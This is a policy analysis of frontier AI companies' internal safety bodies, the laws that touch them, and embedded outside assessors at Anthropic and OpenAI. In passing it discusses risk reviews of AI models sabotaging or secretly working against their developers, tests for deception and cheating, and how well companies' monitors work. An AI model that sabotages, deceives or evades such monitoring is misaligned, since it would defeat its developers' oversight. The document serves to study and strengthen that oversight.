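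Commitment 8 doesn't require companies to give any internal body a right of consent or the power to stop a launch. An oversight committee has to oversee "processes and measures", but it could arguably do so by reading about a launch after it has happened. The Code is more useful for reviewing decisions afterwards. Companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and provide evidence of them when asked by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a chief executive had overruled a safety body, the AI Office could therefore ask to see how. The public has no similar access, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and in some cases don't have to publish the summaries either.

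### California and New York: describe it, then do it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law on 19 December 2025. New York's governor signed a substantial rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

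| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in group revenue the year before | The same |
| What they must publish on governance | How they approach "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that they carry out the framework | How they handle the same thing, "in detail" |
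| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

The governance clause in SB 53 is ten words long and doesn't mention a committee, an officer, a board or a veto (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Another clause requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company could probably satisfy both clauses in a few sentences. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and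 found only partial or vague alignment.

SB 53's duty to "comply with" the framework matters more than its duty to publish one, because a company that ignores its own safety body may be breaking the law if the published framework gives that body a role. The same conduct would have broken only a voluntary promise under the Seoul commitments. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

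SB 53's most concrete requirement for internal governance is in its whistleblower section. A large developer must let staff who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously, and must give the person who made the report monthly updates. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors will hear about some safety disputes even if the chief executive doesn't want them to. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer accused in it, though the law doesn't clearly forbid sharing it. Meta's plan to send every report to its Chief AI Officer might therefore be legal, but it goes against the purpose of the exception.

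New York came closer to requiring a specific post. The original RAISE Act would have made developers designate senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act instead requires them to describe their internal governance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That seems a poor reason to drop this requirement, because naming a responsible person is a specific obligation. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

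New York's version still has two advantages. The phrase "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gives the state grounds to reject a governance section of two or three general sentences, like those xAI and Google DeepMind have published. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. That department mainly regulates banks and insurers, so its staff will probably understand the roles of a second line and an internal auditor.

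### Two documents at OpenAI

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new document serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. The Preparedness Framework contains most of what the public knows about how OpenAI decides on releases. The two documents describe the same bodies quite differently.

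| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The SAG | Determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends whether to release it | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate"; may propose changes to the document |
| The SSC | Oversees management's decisions | Receives material changes to the document "for oversight" |
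| The board of OpenAI Ireland | No stated role | Oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes" and also receives material changes |
| Who decides on a release | OpenAI's leadership | Not stated, with a reference to the older document for "additional detail" |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

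OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, is legally responsible for following the Code, so it makes sense for its directors to have a role. But the new framework gives the SSC, the body that can halt a release, no part in releases. It also doesn't give the Irish board a stated right to refuse a model. The Code's duty to provide enough staff and money applies to whoever holds an assigned job, so for oversight it arguably covers the Irish directors but not the SSC, which needs those resources more.

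OpenAI's new framework also does not name anyone to provide assurance. It mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", the same phrase xAI uses. The full version that OpenAI prepares for the AI Office may name someone.

Critics could object that this arrangement puts OpenAI's strongest rules in the document that the law is least likely to enforce. If OpenAI released a model without asking the SAG, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but it could argue that it hadn't broken the Frontier Governance Framework because the SAG's advice wasn't "available".

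OpenAI says the documents have different purposes. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. In the new framework, OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

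The explanation is reasonable for technical matters. Researchers are still learning how to test for dangerous abilities, and fining a company for every departure from an ambitious plan would lead it to write less ambitious plans. The legal document is also stricter in one respect, because it covers much smaller disasters. But the explanation is less convincing for governance. Whether the SAG must see a model before release isn't an open scientific question, and OpenAI could have copied the main decision rules from Appendix B of the older document into the new one in half a page.

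California might be able to enforce the Preparedness Framework anyway. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. OpenAI also states that the two documents "together" describe its practices. OpenAI would reply that it has clearly identified which document is its framework under the law, and that a reference to "additional detail" doesn't make the detail binding. A court could reasonably rule either way.

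### The same question at Anthropic

Anthropic made a similar split earlier. Williams and Freund note that the company uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) still sets out the RSO's duties and the trust's rights. If the chief executive launched a model that the RSO had refused to approve, he would breach the RSP on its natural reading. Whether California could fine Anthropic for this would depend largely on whether the compliance framework also requires the RSO's approval.

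Risk Reports are less affected by the split. Williams and Freund think the information in them is broadly consistent with what California expects in its reports on catastrophic risk. Companies send those reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services about every three months, covering models they use internally. The reports are confidential, but they give at least one government office a reason to ask questions about a model before it goes on sale.

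Even when the two documents are well written, an employee who wants to know whether a launch broke the rules has to read both, work out which applies and guess which one a regulator would care about. Each company could fix this by publishing a table listing every governance commitment in its voluntary policy and whether the company considers it legally binding.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The White House says Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside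 auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The promise to form a safety team probably changes little at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which have had such teams for years. The promise could matter more at SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI hasn't publicly assigned anyone to decide whether a model is safe to release. But a team can lack any authority over releases, so the companies could keep it without changing who wins a dispute like the one in the test case.

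The standards for internal controls may be the most important part. In corporate governance, an internal control is any procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that two people must sign a large payment. A standard could require a named person to approve each release in writing, or require evaluators to tell a director the same day they find that a model has probably crossed a threshold. It could instead require only "appropriate" controls, which would add nothing to what companies already publish. The outside auditors will also need the standards, because otherwise they would have to check each company against its own rules.

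### What a regulator could penalise

A company would rarely break the law just by lacking a safety body. In California, a company must describe its internal governance practices, and a single responsible manager might be enough. New York will expect more detail, but its law doesn't prescribe a structure either. A company without an internal auditor or an independent monitoring executive would lose the EU Code's safe harbour and have to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangement was as good. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so breaking one has no obvious legal penalty.

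A company takes a bigger risk if it misdescribes a body. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer carries out its framework or manages catastrophic risk in general, so a false claim in a voluntary policy or a blog post could also count. If a company announced that a committee reviewed every major release when the committee had skipped half of them, the attorney general would have a good case. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

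SB 53 gives purely advisory bodies slightly more power than their companies intended. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive launches a model after the SAG has written that its safeguards are inadequate. The law requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the time of the launch. If that summary describes the risk as acceptable and leaves out the SAG's warning, the attorney general could argue that it is misleading, and the warning would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it acted in good faith. The SAG still couldn't stop the launch, but the chief executive's lawyers would have a reason to ask him to delay it.

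Whether a company can lawfully ignore a body depends almost entirely on what it has published:

- At OpenAI, the Frontier Governance Framework rules out deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but OpenAI judges whether it is. Launching without telling the SSC wouldn't clearly break that document, though California's attorney general could turn to the separate agreement that protects the committee's powers.
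- At Google, if DeepMind's safety framework is the one that counts under SB 53, launching a model above a critical level without any internal approval would be a violation. Getting approval from a conveniently chosen body might not be.
- At xAI, the framework gives nobody a stated say over releases, so there is no body for the chief executive to ignore.

Companies with vaguer rules are therefore harder to penalise. G42's published rules require a committee to approve frontier uses of AI, so if both laws applied to G42 and its chief executive went ahead without that approval, the company would be more exposed to penalties than xAI. This gives lawyers a reason to advise companies to write "may" instead of "must", and they will tend to do so. New York's requirement for detail discourages vague rules, but only if the state's new office is willing to reject a vague framework.

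The fines are also small. Companies with the fullest duties under SB 53 earn over $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is at most about 18 hours of revenue. A chief executive who expected a launch to bring in billions wouldn't cancel it to avoid that fine, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might worry them more. The European Commission's power to recall a model is a much more serious threat, because a recall could cost a company its EU sales for as long as it lasted.

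## What outsiders can check, and with what evidence

A company that misdescribes its safety bodies can face penalties in California, and soon in New York, but only if somebody finds out. An outsider who reads that a committee reviews every dangerous model might want to check four claims, each of which takes stronger evidence than the one before: that the committee exists, that it has the power the company describes, that management consulted it about a particular model, and that its objection would have changed the outcome.

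### Four claims about a safety body

A list of members is usually enough to confirm that a body exists, because a journalist can call them. Even hostile critics accept this kind of evidence. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company harshly on its deal with the attorneys general, accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board met the deal's requirement for a second independent director, though it calls this "the bare minimum".

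To check a body's power, an outsider needs the document that grants it and ideally any other document that could revoke it. A summary leaves too much unclear, as it does for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose approval right is based on an unpublished contract.

A rule that management must consult a safety body does not show that management did so. To confirm a consultation, an outsider needs a dated record of what the body received about a specific model and what it replied. OpenAI's main posts about GPT-6 Astra contain no such record for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

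The claim about outcomes is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun a launch to see what difference an objection would have made. The best substitute is a dispute in which the body objected and management backed down despite clearly wanting to go ahead. Suppose a committee is equally likely to have real influence or none, and that a committee with influence wins 90% of its disputes while one without wins 30%, because management sometimes retreats for its own reasons. One win raises the odds that the committee has real influence to 3 to 1 (75%), and a second raises them to 9 to 1 (90%). But if management wanted the delay anyway, either kind of committee would have got it, so the chance stays at 50%. This problem applies to the two delays that the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, described in court, because he also said that nobody had pushed back.

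### Who controls the evidence

The more control a company has over evidence, the more easily it can leave out unfavorable facts. This list starts with the evidence that companies control most.

1. Policy text. The company writes it and can rewrite it. The version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that named three councils proved what DeepMind was willing to promise at the time. It didn't prove that any council had ever met.
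2. System cards and risk reports. The company writes these too, but about particular models and dates, so a false statement is easier to expose. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic used its 186-page report to disclose an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. That proved Anthropic will publish an embarrassing failure. It also proved that for most of a year the company's description of its own safeguards had been wrong without anyone outside being able to tell.
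3. Third-party compliance reviews. The company hires the reviewer and sets the questions, but doesn't write the answers. Anthropic has promised a review about once a year, which has so far given the public little to go on.
4. Embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who work inside a company for a period with agreed access to its systems and staff. They write their own conclusions, though the company decides what they see and can usually black out parts of the result. With deep access to Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. This proved that a well-informed outsider could disagree with Anthropic in public.
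5. Sworn testimony. Opposing lawyers choose the questions, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. Kolter's testimony proved that the SSC had formally asked for two delays, but not which models they affected or whether management minded.
6. Regulators' demands. A regulator with the right powers can insist on documents that the company would rather keep private. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract that defines the SSC's rights. This lets one official check what the committee may do, while the public learns only that the contract exists.
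7. Accounts by staff. The company controls these least, although it can make speaking out expensive. One example is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test in India, part of which Microsoft at first denied and later conceded.

Evidence that a company has less control over isn't always more reliable. A former employee may be mistaken or angry, or may have seen only part of what happened. Kokotajlo, for example, was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft's correction made his account much stronger.

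Most of the public evidence on internal safety bodies comes from policy texts and system cards, which show what a company has promised. Companies sometimes also use system cards to report whether a body reviewed a model, as OpenAI did for the SAG in its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini. These documents will rarely show that management lost an argument, because managers approve them before publication.

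### Anthropic's yearly compliance review

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

A reviewer could still largely determine whether Anthropic consulted the right people. They could check whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approved each Risk Report, whether the directors and trustees promptly received it along with the staff's criticism, and whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted text.

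A procedural review couldn't establish whether the RSO was right to approve a report, or what would have happened if he had refused. Even if the chief executive had replaced a stubborn RSO with a more agreeable one, the reviewer might still find every signature in place.

It isn't clear that Anthropic has published the result of any such compliance review. The policy doesn't require it to publish the result, name the reviewer, or send the findings to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust must approve the people who review Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't mention any role for it in choosing who does the compliance review.

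The compliance review probably helps Anthropic's managers more than anyone outside. The reviewer could easily change that by publishing a two-page letter listing each procedural commitment and whether Anthropic had kept it. The letter needn't contain technical secrets, since the review doesn't cover technical judgements.

### What reviewers have found in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments have a longer public record, and METR has written most of the published ones. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It also reviewed a revised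 version and published both reviews.

The most critical review followed in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely.

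METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", which could matter in a small sample. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

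This is a good example of what an outside reviewer adds. Under Anthropic's procedure, internal critics, the RSO and the chief executive should all read a Risk Report before publication. They missed the miscounted answer, or at least it was in the version that METR received. METR's finding shows that the RSO's approval doesn't guarantee that a report's argument holds up, though it doesn't show that he was careless.

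The terms given to outside reviewers have varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of the August report using only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

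METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on much deeper access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR sensibly responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

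The public therefore saw the full lightweight review, but only a version of the thorough one with much of its evidence missing. An assessor who sees more has more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. It matters more whether the assessor can, as METR could, publish an unwelcome conclusion and explain which missing evidence it depends on.

Readers of the November assessment still have to rely on METR's judgement where evidence is missing, though that is better than relying on Anthropic's. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different view.

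These reviews examine the reasoning that Anthropic's leaders approved rather than how they decided, and none was designed to test the RSO or the trust. Reviewers could learn more about the decisions if Anthropic also gave them the internal criticism that the RSO and chief executive read with the Risk Report. The policy commits Anthropic to sharing the report with reviewers, but not the criticism. A reviewer who saw both could tell the public whether the RSO and chief executive had approved a report over serious objections from staff.

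METR has also tried assessing companies instead of single models or reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR needed their approval to disclose any non-public information. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, regardless of when companies launch models. The same format would suit a check on safety bodies, which do some of their most important work between launches.

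### Assessors who move in

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, argues for placing external evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. A safety committee is one of those controls, so an evaluator working inside the company is well placed to see whether it works.

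Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors access. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

The terms for METR look generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six METR researchers with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally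 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's November assessment came out under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The two organisations may have agreed those terms before the new arrangement began. METR's next few publications should show whether the narrower categories change what Anthropic redacts.

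Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison is helpful but a little flattering, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't ask that authority to remove the examiner, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

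### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own accounts: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

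| Assessor | What it will assess | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | How to monitor, debug and align models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |
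| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later how well OpenAI's monitors work | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's terms show the trade-offs most clearly. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many records from training and testing, selected internal evaluations and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

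Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap because the models behind the Hugging Face incident were internal-only at the time.

Apollo's assessors can't publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This restriction matters even more for checking a safety body. If an engineer told them that the SAG opposed a release and the chief executive overruled it, they couldn't report this on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, which is an important protection.

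There is no sign that any of the four will see how the SAG or the SSC deliberates. The access that OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce describe covers models, code, data, monitoring records, technical documents and conversations with researchers. None of the three mentions access to the SAG's recommendations or the SSC's minutes. The safety documents that Transluce can read might show what evidence the SAG received, but probably not how the group assessed it.

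Under the arrangement, Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC, which otherwise depends heavily on what management tells it. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. If that process fails, Transluce can take a concern directly to the SSC.

This could produce the best evidence yet on whether the SSC can overrule management. If OpenAI refused access to some records, the SSC told it to hand them over, and Transluce published what happened, outsiders would know when the dispute occurred and how it ended. The stakes would be lower than in stopping a launch, but the case would show more about the SSC's authority than another delay that nobody opposed.

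### How close this is to what Altman promised

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several other researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short.

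Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx objected because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

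That restriction could also discourage the people with the most to say. An employee who believed management had ignored the SAG would have to approach Apollo knowing that OpenAI would learn of the contact before any substantive conversation began.

Apollo has become more openly unhappy with the terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought it might be unable to reach a definite finding.

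OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and OpenAI noted that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

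Starting small is reasonable when outsiders will see some of the company's most valuable secrets. But OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise by early December, and Anthropic's published terms come noticeably closer to it. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He welcomes the pilot and thinks it may satisfy OpenAI's separate promises to the White House, but he thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

Goodfire's independence is also a concern. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work. Its research for OpenAI may be excellent, but an assessor whose main audience is OpenAI's staff will tell the public less.

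*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That delay is clearly right for security flaws, since publishing early would help attackers, but it suits findings about governance less well. If an assessor discovered that the SAG had never seen a model before its release, attackers couldn't exploit that finding, and a promise to consult the group next time wouldn't correct the earlier decision.

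### A letter to the oversight bodies

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October 2026. The following week, in a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the SSC, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, that the dismissals bore directly on those bodies' responsibility for safety.

All three had worked on matters such bodies should care about. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang had helped lead the programme that produces the company's written arguments that a model is safe. Balesni had worked on tests of whether models do what their developers intend, and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable.

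The letter is mostly a defence against accusations then in circulation:

- They denied being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. The article, they wrote, had undermined their own work.
- Korbak and Balesni said that they had dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs. According to the letter, OpenAI was making up its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
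- Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the company to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

They recommended that OpenAI go ahead with embedded assessors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat, that it preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and that it set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

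This is one side of an employment dispute. The letter doesn't quote OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so readers can't tell from it whether the dismissals were fair. A company may have good grounds to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if they do valuable safety work. It is also unclear whether the SSC, the SAG or the council replied.

OpenAI at least partly answered the first recommendation in practice by signing agreements with METR and the other three assessors about a month later, so the dismissals didn't end that work. Korbak was unimpressed, and NPR quotes him calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

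The researchers mention in passing that Balesni had discussed his work with board members as well as senior executives. This may be the most useful detail for someone trying to check OpenAI's safety bodies. It suggests that safety staff could reach some directors without waiting for a formal briefing, which might be the SSC's best protection against a chief executive who kept bad news from it. But the researchers also write that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, both the directors and the public could lose a source of information that management doesn't control.

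### What companies have reason to keep secret

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law, protect intellectual property and personal privacy, and avoid helping anyone do harm. Attackers could learn where to start from a public account of why a committee distrusted a particular safeguard. Details of a training method might help a competitor catch up, which could cost the company money and make the AI race more dangerous.

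Confidentiality can also make advice more honest. If every dissent in the SAG became a headline, its members might stop dissenting, or OpenAI might pick people who never do. This is a better reason for keeping the discussion private than for hiding whether it took place. Companies could publish several facts at little cost:

- who sits on each body, who appoints them and who can remove them
- the date on which the body reviewed each major model, and whether it supported the release
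- how many times a year it objected, and how often management overruled it
- the result of any outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures

The yearly count of reviews and objections is perhaps the least harmful information to disclose. A competitor or a terrorist would learn almost nothing from hearing that a committee had objected twice in twelve reviews. Kolter disclosed roughly half of this information in court, and there is no obvious sign that it harmed OpenAI.

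Counts of a committee's objections can mislead. A committee might have none to report because staff fix problems before it meets. A company might also encourage a few harmless objections to make its committee look rigorous. Someone independent needs to examine the cases behind the counts.

An embedded assessor could do this in a few days by choosing three recent releases, reading what the safety body received and wrote about each, and interviewing one member who had doubts. The public report would need only a few sentences per release to say whether management consulted the body in time, whether the body objected, and what management did next. No company has announced such an assessment, although Anthropic's agreement may allow one, since METR can publish its own assessments of the company's practices as well as its models.

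### What outsiders can confirm now

In this table, "confirmed" means a claim has support from a regulator, a sworn witness, a former employee or a legal filing that the company can face penalties for falsifying. The SAG's existence counts as confirmed partly because three former employees wrote to it.

| Body | It exists | It has the stated power | Management consulted it on a particular model | Its objection would change the outcome |
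|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Stated by the company only | Stated by the company only | Stated by the company only | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Confirmed | Confirmed for electing directors; stated by the company only for approving Risk Reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Confirmed | Stated by the company only | Stated by the company only, and only for some models | Unknown |
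| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Confirmed | Confirmed, though its exact extent is unclear | Confirmed in general; unknown for any named model | Unknown; two delays confirmed, but no dispute |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Stated by the company only | Stated by the company only | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft's executive officers for AI governance | Stated by the company only | Stated by the company only | Unknown | Unknown |
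| G42's frontier AI committee | Stated by the company only | Stated by the company only | Unknown | Unknown |
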